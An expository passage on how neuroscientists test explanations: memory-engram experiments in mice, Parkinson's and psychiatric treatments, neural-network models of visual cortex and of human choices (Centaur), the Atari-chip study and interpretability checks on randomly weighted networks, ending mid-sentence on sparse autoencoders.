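Research on memory has used nearly every kind of intervention. Some of it began with the finding that mice need the protein CREB for long-term but not short-term memory. Bickle describes how Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to increase CREB in about 15% of the neurons in part of the amygdala, then taught mice to fear a tone. Learning to fear a tone normally activates about 25% of the neurons there. If the extra CREB made no difference, just under 4% of the neurons (0.15 × 0.25) should have both had extra CREB and taken part in the memory.

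Neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as the others to be active when the mice recalled the tone. At that rate, the 15% of neurons with extra CREB would have made up 35% to 41% of the active neurons. When the researchers interfered with CREB in some neurons, those neurons were one-twelfth as likely as the others to be active. Neurons therefore seem to compete to take part in a memory, and CREB affects which ones do.

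Researchers could target the neurons involved in a memory once they knew which ones were likely to take part. Yu Zhou and colleagues temporarily silenced the neurons with extra CREB, and the mice showed less fear of the tone until the silencing wore off. Jin-Hee Han and colleagues killed the neurons after training, and the fear never returned. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no effect. These results suggest that Han and colleagues had erased the memory, but the mice might have behaved the same way if they had lost only the link between the tone and their fear.

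In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether activating memory cells was enough to produce recall. They used mice in which very active neurons made a light-sensitive protein, unless the mice were taking a drug that prevented this. The researchers stopped the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in a box, and then restarted the drug. In one part of the hippocampus, this tagged the cells that had been active during the shocks. Later, the researchers put the mice in a different box, where they had not been shocked, and shone light on the tagged cells. The mice froze while the light was on. Activating tagged cells did not cause freezing in mice that had explored a box without being shocked.

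The same laboratory reported in 2013 that it had created a false memory. The researchers tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, then activated those cells while shocking the mice in another box. The mice later froze when returned to the harmless box, but not in a box they had never seen. The tagged cells must therefore have carried information specific to the harmless box, since a general fear signal would have made the mice freeze anywhere.

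Silencing such cells can have equally specific effects. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, Trouche and colleagues tagged the 6% of neurons in one part of the hippocampus that had been active in the place where mice received cocaine. When they silenced these neurons, other, previously quiet neurons became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. But the review warns that brief and lasting silencing can have very different effects, so memory experiments are open to the same doubts as the experiments on rats and finches.

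### What remains unknown about how memories are stored

These experiments show that activating a small group of hippocampal cells can trigger a memory, or at least the behaviour that normally goes with it. They do not show how the brain stores the memory's content. Freezing is a crude measure, because a mouse that freezes may be remembering the box, the shock or just a feeling of danger. The researchers knew what each memory was about only because they had tagged the cells during the event. Nobody can yet examine an unfamiliar mouse's cells and tell which box it was afraid of.

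Researchers are even unsure which physical changes matter for memory. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues, also in the MIT laboratory, tagged cells while mice learned to fear a box, then gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, the mice hardly froze in the box, and the synapses of their tagged cells had not strengthened as they normally would. Yet activating the tagged cells with light still made the mice freeze. Ryan and colleagues suggested that the pattern of connections between the cells stores the memory, and that stronger synapses are needed mainly to retrieve it. The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that stronger synapses are the memory.

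A different experiment came closer to creating a memory with known content. In 2019, Gisella Vetere and colleagues stimulated the part of a mouse's smell system that responds to one particular odour, together with a pathway associated with reward or punishment. The mice later approached or avoided the real odour, although they had never smelled it before. The researchers could do this because they already knew where signals about that odour enter the brain, but most of what a person remembers about a holiday has no such entry point.

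Mace and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should define a memory trace as a pattern of causes and effects that different sets of cells could produce, rather than as a stable physical thing. This definition would fit memories that move to other cells over time, but so far it frames the question without explaining how any particular memory works.

### Treatments as tests of understanding

Treatments are also interventions, and doctors can observe their effects in large numbers of people. In 1957, the Swedish pharmacologist Arvid Carlsson gave rabbits reserpine, a drug that depletes dopamine and related chemicals, and they stopped moving. L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, soon made them active again. In 1960, Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz in Vienna reported that people who had died with Parkinson's disease had very little dopamine in a part of the brain that helps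 control movement. Within a year, Hornykiewicz and the neurologist Walther Birkmayer were giving patients L-DOPA, and some who had been unable to sit up could walk.

Few treatments have followed as directly from an explanation as L-DOPA, although Krakauer and colleagues object that the explanation leaves open why less dopamine should mean slower movement. But the drug doesn't stop dopamine cells from dying, and after some years it often causes involuntary movements.

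Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver rapid pulses of current, was discovered more by luck. Surgeons used to treat severe tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, and they passed current through a probe to find the right spot. In 1987, Alim-Louis Benabid and colleagues in Grenoble reported that fast pulses could suppress the tremor without destroying tissue. Surgeons later began placing the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus instead, partly because Hagai Bergman and colleagues had found in 1990 that destroying this nucleus relieved similar symptoms in monkeys.

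Bergman's result fitted the theory of the time, which was that an overactive subthalamic nucleus made other cells suppress movement. But the theory also implied that destroying part of the globus pallidus, a neighbouring structure, would cause or worsen involuntary movements, and in patients the operation reduced them. Deep brain stimulation has helped many thousands of patients, although researchers still disagree about whether it works by silencing cells, exciting nerve fibres or disrupting an abnormal rhythm.

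The main types of psychiatric drug also came before any good explanation of how they work. In 1949, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxin in urine caused mania. He tested this idea on guinea pigs, using a lithium salt because it dissolved well, and noticed that the animals became placid. He then tried lithium on manic patients, and several improved dramatically. His theory was wrong, but lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, came from a search for drugs to use in surgery. Doctors discovered one of the first antidepressants, iproniazid, when it made tuberculosis patients unexpectedly cheerful.

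By the mid-1970s, researchers had found that the more tightly an antipsychotic binds to a certain dopamine receptor, the smaller the dose patients need. This explained a good deal about the drugs, but many researchers also took it as evidence that too much dopamine causes schizophrenia. That doesn't follow, just as aspirin's ability to relieve headaches doesn't mean that a lack of aspirin causes them. In 2024, American regulators approved a drug for schizophrenia that acts on receptors for another chemical, acetylcholine. Its main ingredient had been developed for Alzheimer's disease, and researchers noticed by chance that it reduced psychotic symptoms.

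A correct explanation may also fail to produce a treatment. In 1993, researchers found the gene that causes Huntington's disease when a short DNA sequence within it repeats too many times. A test can predict with near certainty that someone with enough repeats will become ill if they live long enough. Yet in 2021, the drug company Roche stopped giving patients a drug that lowers levels of the harmful protein, because those who received it most often were doing worse than those on a placebo. By 2025, no approved treatment slowed the disease, although that September the company uniQure reported promising results from a small gene therapy trial.

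Researchers found the gene responsible for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills motor neurons, two years after the Huntington's gene, and this time a treatment followed. Patients lack a working copy of the gene but have a similar one that makes a little of the same protein. The drug nusinersen, approved in the United States in 2016, makes this spare gene produce more of it. Many treated babies who would once have died have survived, and some have learned to sit or walk. A treatment followed for this disease and not for Huntington's probably more because of the spare gene than because scientists understood its cause better.

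In *Elusive Cures* (2025), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust asks why so much brain research has produced so few new treatments. She argues that researchers have too often thought of brain disorders as a row of falling dominoes, in which the task is to find the right one and stop it. She thinks the brain is more like the weather, a system full of feedback in which changing one part can have unexpected effects elsewhere. If she is right, treating a brain disorder would mean learning to steer the whole system.

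The finch results support Rust's picture, since HVC first failed and then adjusted when it lost its input from Nif. But researchers developed both L-DOPA and nusinersen by finding something missing and replacing it, an approach that fits the domino picture. Her argument seems most persuasive for conditions such as depression, where nobody has found a single cause that most patients share. Even there, progress may be slow for other reasons. Trials are expensive, many drugs can't get from the blood into the brain, and one diagnosis may cover several different illnesses.

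## Models that predict brain activity and behaviour

Controlling a system as complicated as the brain requires predicting how it will respond, and some of the best predictions now come from artificial neural networks. Some researchers use a network's activations for a picture to predict how an animal's neurons will respond to the same picture. Others train networks to predict which option a person will choose in an experiment. These networks often predict much better than hand-designed models, but scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the networks explain anything.

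### How an artificial network becomes a model of neurons

Suppose a researcher records a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looks at 1,000 photographs. She puts the same photographs through a network that someone has trained to name objects. The network's units form layers, each of which passes its outputs to the next, and she notes the activations in one layer. She then looks for the weighted sum of these activations that best matches the neuron:

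predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

The a's are the activations for a given photograph, and the w's and c are numbers she fits. This sum is a linear map, and the network and the map together form an encoding model. She might fit the map with 800 photographs and test it on the other 200.

Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, point out that the map may draw on information that the network contains but does not use to recognise objects. For example, the activations might reveal how bright a photograph is even if brightness has no effect on the network's answer. The activations would then predict the activity of a neuron that responds to brightness, even though the network and the monkey might recognise objects in quite different ways.

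A neuron also responds slightly differently each time the monkey sees the same photograph, and no model can predict the random part. The noise ceiling is the expected correlation between a perfect model's predictions and the recorded responses. It is the square root of the recording's reliability, which is the correlation between responses to the same photographs on two occasions. This is the formula for the limit on correlations between brain scans and questionnaires, simplified because a model's predictions contain no noise.

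If the reliability is 0.49, the ceiling is √0.49, or 0.7. A model with a raw correlation of 0.42 then has a corrected correlation of 0.42/0.7, or 0.6. Squaring this gives 0.36, so the model accounts for 36% of the explainable variance, but only about 18% of the total variance. The correction is fair, but it depends on measuring the reliability well. If the researcher had estimated the reliability at 0.36, the same model would seem to account for 49% of the explainable variance. Even a score of 100% would not show that the network works the way the brain does.

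### Predicting and controlling the visual cortex

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues used this method on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system that helps it recognise objects. They found that networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained the networks on brain recordings. Their best network accounted for about half of the explainable variance in those responses. Its last layer predicted the inferior temporal cortex best, and a middle layer was better at predicting V4, an earlier visual area.

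In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas and how closely their mistakes resemble those of people and monkeys. Networks that were better at recognising objects had tended to predict brain activity better too. Schrimpf and colleagues found that this trend weakened among the networks that were best at recognition, where further improvement brought little or no gain in predicting the brain.

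Researchers can instead train a network directly on recordings. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that the best model for mice was trained this way, and cites a study in which training on other visual tasks first had offered little benefit. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from several mice watching videos. They could adapt it to a new mouse with relatively little data, and it predicted responses to kinds of stimulus that were not in its training data, such as noise patterns. They call it a foundation model, meaning a network trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses.

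Such a model lets researchers test thousands of stimuli on a computer and show an animal only the most promising ones. Grujičić and Illari describe a similar use in a 2019 monkey study by Pouya Bashivan and colleagues, who used a network to design artificial images that should make chosen sites in V4 respond more strongly than they did to any of a set of natural images. The images often had this effect. In other tests, the researchers tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet.

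This is a form of control, and nobody could have designed the images by intuition. But the researchers changed only what the monkey saw and did not intervene directly in its brain. Their success shows that the model can predict which images will drive a V4 neuron, but not that it can predict what would happen if someone silenced that neuron.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session in words. One session might describe two slot machines and then list which machine the person chose each time and how much it paid. To make their model, Centaur, the researchers took Llama, a language model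 that Meta had trained on vast amounts of text, and trained it further to predict the choices.

The researchers tested Centaur on the one in ten participants whose data they had left out of training. Their measure was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56. Since e⁻⁰·⁴⁴ is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. It scored better than these models in all but one of the experiments.

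The comparison favoured Centaur because it received all of a person's earlier choices and could adapt to that person's habits, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model with a single set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists often fit such models to each person separately.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one with three slot machines, it scored 0.42, while a psychological model fitted to a two-machine task scored 0.98. Guessing evenly among three machines would score ln 3, or 1.10, so almost nothing the psychological model had learned carried over. Centaur had an advantage here too, because its training included tasks with more than three options.

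Binz and colleagues then used linear maps from each network's activations to predict brain scans of 94 people making choices. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although neither network had been trained on brain data. When the researchers repeated this with scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007.

### What Centaur's critics found

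According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that the AI model Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. It also gave reaction times of a thousandth of a second, which no human could achieve. Bowers concluded that nobody can trust the model beyond its training data.

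In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) asked whether Centaur's predictions depend on what each task is about. They chose the four tasks on which the model had done best and altered the text in three ways. In the first version, they removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In the second, they replaced the instructions with a command to always answer "J". In the third, they removed everything except the list of choices.

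Centaur predicted people's choices less well after each change, so it uses the text. But it still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers. Xie and Zhu had reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

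The misleading instruction is the least convincing of these tests. The text showed a participant who had often pressed other keys, so a sensible person asked to predict the next choice would also have ignored the instruction to answer "J". The version with only the choices is much stronger evidence. If a model can beat the best psychological models of a task using only a list of key presses, then beating them is little evidence that a model captures how people think about the task.

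Other critics argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method would probably fit any data with some regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing only outputs could make a system that thinks and one that doesn't appear equivalent. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments but says the model has not been severely tested on the effects that matter most to psychological theories.

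Binz and colleagues answered part of this criticism in advance. They described Centaur as a computational model that somebody still has to translate into a theory, and gave an example of how to do so. Their example used an experiment in which people saw two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of varying reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues formalised this rule and scored it with a measure that penalises poor predictions and extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the rule scored 181.7 while Centaur scored 72.5.

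They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In each, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7. The new rule is a short, easy-to-understand description of how people might weigh advice, but the researchers refined and tested it on the same participants, so it needs checking on others.

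In this example, Centaur served as a practical version of the noise ceiling. Its predictions showed how much of people's behaviour a better explanation might predict and where the current one failed, but Centaur itself explained nothing. A model can be used this way even if it relies on shortcuts, as long as they don't lead researchers to try to explain what are only habits in pressing keys.

Researchers could also use Centaur in place of participants when they plan experiments. Musslick (2025) compares the potential of a reliable simulator with that of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a simulator could be useful without explaining anything, but the 256 digits are a good reason to check Centaur's answers against those of real people.

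### Whether accuracy comes at the cost of understanding

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists now have to choose between models that predict well and models that help them understand the brain. One of her examples is the software that lets a paralysed person move a cursor or a robotic arm. It has to work out the intended movement from neurons in the motor cortex. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues did this with a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction, θₚ, and fires less as the movement turns away from it:

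firing rate = b + k cos(θ − θₚ)

If b is 20 spikes per second and k is 10, the neuron fires 30 times a second for its preferred direction, 20 times for a movement at right angles and 10 times for the opposite direction. To find the intended movement, the software weights each neuron's preferred direction by an amount that depends on its firing, then adds the weighted directions together. Researchers now think the cosine rule is wrong for typical neurons and that preferred directions are not evenly spread, though the method assumes they are. But anyone who knows the formula can see roughly what would happen if half the neurons fell silent.

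In 2012, David Sussillo and colleagues used an artificial network with feedback loops instead, and users reached their targets faster than with a more traditional decoder. The network was built without explicit assumptions about what the neurons represent, and its designers could not write down the rule it had learned. Chirimuuta borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who says a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The cosine model passes this test, but the network does not. In her view, such a network predicts what neurons will do without explaining why they encode movement in one way and not another.

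Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, quote her published conclusion that models of neural systems are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". They agree that a complicated model is harder to understand, but deny that it must leave scientists understanding the brain less well, because understanding a model is different from using it to understand the brain. They imagine that Bob perfectly understands his two-factor model, while Alice often gets her five-factor model slightly wrong. If the real system has five factors, Alice may still predict its behaviour better than Bob, and Crook and Kästner say that she understands the system better.

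Their example assumes that Alice's five factors correspond to the five in the real system, but nobody knows whether the units of a trained network correspond to anything in the brain. Without that assumption, her model might predict the system better without explaining it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Thompson notes that critics accuse neuroscientists who use such networks of replacing one black box with another.

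Crook and Kästner describe a study of working memory that better supports their view. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items for a short time. In some of the networks, the connections could briefly change strength, as real synapses do. Both types coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections performed better when connections were removed, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. Although each network was complicated, the difference between the two types was simple, so the researchers could learn something about what changeable synapses might be for without interpreting every weight.

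Chirimuuta is therefore right about a single trained network that nobody has analysed. The trade-off she describes is less of a problem for research that compares many networks, because researchers choose the task, the architecture and the training procedure, and know exactly what they changed.

### Whether hard tasks have only a few solutions

Rosa Cao and Yamins go further and defend these networks as mechanistic explanations. They argue that every mechanistic explanation leaves out some details, so a network need not have a unit for each neuron. Two monkeys' brains don't match neuron for neuron either. If a linear map is enough to predict one monkey's neural responses from another's, and the same kind of map can predict a monkey's neural responses from a network's units, then it's reasonable to think the network shares the monkeys' mechanism.

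They also say that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways. A brain and a network that can both recognise thousands of objects in any position may therefore have arrived at similar solutions. This would answer Chirimuuta's question about why neurons respond as they do, since it traces their responses to the task. Like a minimal-model explanation, it treats most physical differences between systems as irrelevant.

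The strength of this argument depends on how few solutions a task has. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks on the orbits of planets. The networks predicted the orbits accurately, but tests found no sign that they had learned Newton's laws. Cao and Yamins could reply that predicting orbits is too easy to force a network towards the true mechanism. Recognising objects is much harder, but there is evidence that it also has more than one solution.

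In 2022, Bowers and colleagues collected much of the evidence that neural networks recognise objects differently from people. In one experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape and called it a cat, while a standard network usually went by the texture and called it an elephant. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things also have fur, so a network that detects fur could predict the responses of a neuron that detects the shape. Bowers and colleagues conclude that predicting responses to photographs well is poor evidence that a network works the way the brain does, and that researchers should test networks with the controlled experiments psychologists have used on people for decades.

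Some later networks rely much more on shape, so the preference for texture is not a permanent fault of the approach. Crook and Kästner suggest discarding that preference and keeping the properties that match evidence from brains, such as how the networks build complex features from simple ones. This is sensible, but it means using evidence from outside the model to decide which parts of it to believe.

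In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete raised a different problem, using grid cells. These neurons fire when an animal passes through regularly spaced points that form a triangular grid. Several groups had trained networks to track their position from their own movements and had found units that behaved like grid cells, which suggested that the task itself explains why brains have them. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 such networks with different settings. Most learned the task, but only a small minority developed anything like a grid, and those grids depended on specific choices about how the network's output encoded position.

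Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier networks, replied that their mathematical theory already predicted which design choices would produce grids. If they are right, the networks still support a narrower explanation, in which grid cells follow from the task together with a particular way of representing places. The researchers would then need separate evidence that the brain represents places that way.

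### What would show a shared mechanism

| Model | Prediction | Control | Mechanism | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-recognition networks | Yes, though often not for unusual images | Yes, by choosing what the animal sees | Disputed | Partly, since the task is known |
| Wang and colleagues' model of mouse visual cortex | Yes, including new kinds of stimulus | Probably, by choosing what the animal sees | No | No |
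| Centaur | Yes, in tasks similar to its training | Little evidence | No | No, though it helped researchers find a simple rule |

To find out whether a network and a brain share a mechanism or only an output, researchers have to interfere with the parts, because different mechanisms can give the same correct output but make different errors when a part fails. For example, decimal and binary versions of Marr's cash register will both show 47 for the same shopping. If the tens digit of the decimal register sticks at 0, it shows 7. If the digit that stands for 8 sticks at 0 in the binary register, it shows 39.

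In 2022, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love translated recorded brain activity into network activations, substituted these for the activations in one layer, and checked whether the network could still recognise objects. If early visual areas perform the same function as early layers, their activity should have worked best in those layers. Instead, activity from every visual area they tested worked best in the later layers. This conflicts with the match between areas and layers that linear maps had suggested. Grujičić and Illari conclude from such conflicts that these networks have improved prediction and control but do not yet explain how the brain recognises objects.

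A more decisive experiment would alter the brain as well. Researchers would use recordings to match parts of a network to groups of neurons in a monkey. They would then disable one part of the network and note which objects it confused. They would predict that the monkey would confuse the same objects when they briefly silenced the matching neurons. Because a linear map matches each neuron to a mixture of units, they would have to remove that mixture from the network's activity instead of deleting a single unit.

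They would also need a second network that predicted the recordings equally well but made different mistakes after the ablation. Without it, a match between the first network's mistakes and the monkey's might mean only that any damaged system would easily confuse some objects. They would have to repeat the experiment in several monkeys, because if silencing the same area led two monkeys to make different mistakes, no single network could match both.

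## Testing the methods on systems with known answers

Researchers who record from a brain, map its wiring or disable part of it can't look up the right answer afterwards, but they can test these methods on something people already understand, such as a machine. A method that misleads them about the machine might still work on a brain, but they would need a reason to think so. Even if a method passes the test, it could still fail on brains, which may be harder to understand.

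In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined how his colleagues would study a radio. They would collect many identical radios, fire metal particles at them from close range and note which damage caused which fault. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real study, similar in spirit, of a chip more complicated than a radio.

### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

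The machine was an early Atari games console's microprocessor, which has 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches. Enthusiasts had used hot acid to remove the casing of a nearly identical chip, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out every connection. They then built a simulation accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started each one and drew its images.

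Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, each of which stores one number. Circuits called adders do the addition. An adder for one binary digit receives a digit from each number and a carry from the previous column. It outputs 1 if one or all three of these are 1, and passes a carry to the next column if at least two are. Each adder is made of logic gates, which are each made of a few transistors.

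Jonas and Kording tested how much of this they could recover with standard neuroscience methods, starting with the wiring. They took the area that contains three of the registers and ran a program that sorts parts into types by their connections. Some of the groups made sense. One contained transistors that store values in time with the chip's clock, and another controlled when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. But the transistors are all physically alike, and the groups did not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

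Next, they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first image of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped every game. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

Each of the 186 transistors does something simple, such as part of an addition, and has no special connection with any game, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". A game presumably fails if it needs that operation while starting up. Forcing a transistor on is also a crude lesion, since it may disrupt circuits that removing the transistor would not affect.

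Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared the transistors' firing with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors fired most at a particular brightness, much as some visual neurons do. Yet none of their five example transistors directly helps set the brightness. Their firing probably differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness.

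Pairs of transistors showed almost no correlation, but groups of 64 switched on together in ways that independent transistors would not. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in groups of neurons, and some hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The pattern is probably a poor guide to that, since transistors also produce it and they interact in a much simpler way.

Averaging the activity within each region of the chip, as a brain scan does, revealed rhythms that differed between regions. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, but many neuroscientists see similar rhythms in the brain as clues to how its regions compute and communicate.

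To estimate which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, a common method in brain research. It tests whether the past activity of region X helps to predict region Y:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + … + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves the prediction of Y. The method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, and that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the chip's status signals. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

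Finally, the researchers recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and used a program to summarise the activity as a mixture of six patterns. Two patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals are real and important, but the researchers recognised them by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

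None of the seven methods revealed that the chip contains an adder or that it works by carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording may be a little harsh about some of the results, since discovering that the chip has a clock would be real progress for someone who had never seen a chip. Their most important evidence may be the simulation itself. It includes every part of the chip and predicts the state of every transistor and the effect of any lesion, but nobody could learn from it what the chip computes without much more work. Similarly, neuroscientists might still need much more work to learn what a brain computes even if they had a perfect simulation of it.

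### Objections to the chip study

Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is very different from a brain and warn against generalising too readily. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and can take over from damaged neighbours. But they also point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small, has only one type of transistor and does the same thing every time, and an experimenter can measure or change anything in it. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain.

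This reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. In the barn owl's midbrain, for example, recordings and lesions support the same conclusion. On the chip, Jonas and Kording mostly used each method by itself and did not follow up their results with further experiments.

Starting a video game is also a poor experiment, because it uses many of the chip's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, but they reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even a simple task requires an animal to pay attention, perceive and move. That is true of much research on people and other mammals, but the work on owls, eye position and the fly's compass shows that experimenters can sometimes come close to isolating one computation.

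Some neuroscientists might object that they would never use these methods so mechanically. Jonas and Kording say that they wanted to test naive use, and that graduate students learn these methods in courses. They also say that a better theory would have helped. If they had known that chips contain adders, they could have looked for one by controlling the inputs to part of the chip and watching its outputs. Their study is therefore good evidence against relying on more data and standard analyses, but much weaker evidence against research that starts from a theory of what a circuit does.

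### Testing methods on trained networks

Artificial neural networks are more like brains than a chip is, and researchers can measure and change them just as freely. In 2022, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag used a small network that played an arcade game to test how well lesions reveal what each part contributes. They disabled its units and connections one at a time and then in combination. The single lesions gave biased results and missed important details that the combined lesions revealed.

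To work out each part's contribution from combined lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. In principle, a researcher starts with every part disabled, restores the parts in every possible order, and averages the improvement that each part brings when its turn comes. The simplest cases have only two parts:

| | Effect of disabling one part | Shapley value of each part |
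|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough for the task | 0 | ½ |
| The task needs both parts | 1 | ½ |

In the first row, whichever part the researcher restores first brings the whole improvement, while in the second row the part restored second does. The Shapley values always add up to the network's total performance, which is fairer than giving two working parts a score of zero. But they are the same in both rows, so to find out whether the parts back each other up or only work together, a researcher still has to look at the individual combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each extra part and passes a million at 20 parts, so researchers can try only a sample in a large network.

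In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes routinely testing neuroscience's methods on such networks. She considers it an advantage that nobody knows how most trained networks work, because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. They would check a result by using it to predict the effect of an intervention and then carrying out the intervention, rather than by comparing the result with a known answer.

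Suppose a network can read handwritten digits in blurred or speckled images, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns that represent the digit and patterns that represent the speckling. If the analysis is right, removing the speckling patterns should make the network better at reading digits. Lindsay would grade each method on each network, on a scale from results that nobody can interpret to predictions that an experiment confirms. She wants researchers to choose the tests in advance and publish the failures. Some methods would be hard to test this way, because most artificial networks have no random noise and nothing like brain rhythms.

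Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks that cast doubt on a common assumption among neuroscientists that a neuron with a strong preference for one kind of stimulus must be important for processing it. In these networks, such preferences mattered much less than the assumption would suggest, and were sometimes associated with worse performance.

In a later paper, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and David Bau again argue that neuroscience needs such tests. According to The Transmitter, Lindsay has also proposed merging research on brains and on AI systems into a single field, and thinks neuroscience would gain the most.

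### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test a method on a network that has learned nothing, so that any explanation of a learned ability must be wrong, just as others tested brain scanning on a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such a test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts some property from a network's activations, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about language.

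The probe had found real information. Even with random weights, a network has different activations for "superb" and "dull", and a probe can learn which activations tend to go with praise. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network itself works out whether a review is favourable.

The proposed remedy is to compare a trained network with many random copies of it, instead of with guessing. The researchers run the same analysis on every copy and calculate:

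p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Even 20 random networks can be enough, because p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, if none of them matches the trained one. The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on three kinds of probe:

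| What the probe looks for | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | Better in every layer | No clear difference in any layer |
| Each word's part of speech | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Better | Better by the last layers |

BERT may still have learned something about praise and blame despite the result for film reviews, since its lead over the random networks tended to grow in later layers. For the place names, the researchers used another model, Pythia, and randomised everything except the learned numbers that represent each word. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so most of what looked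 like a map inside the network was already present in the numbers for each word.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, which are among the most popular tools for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

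activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

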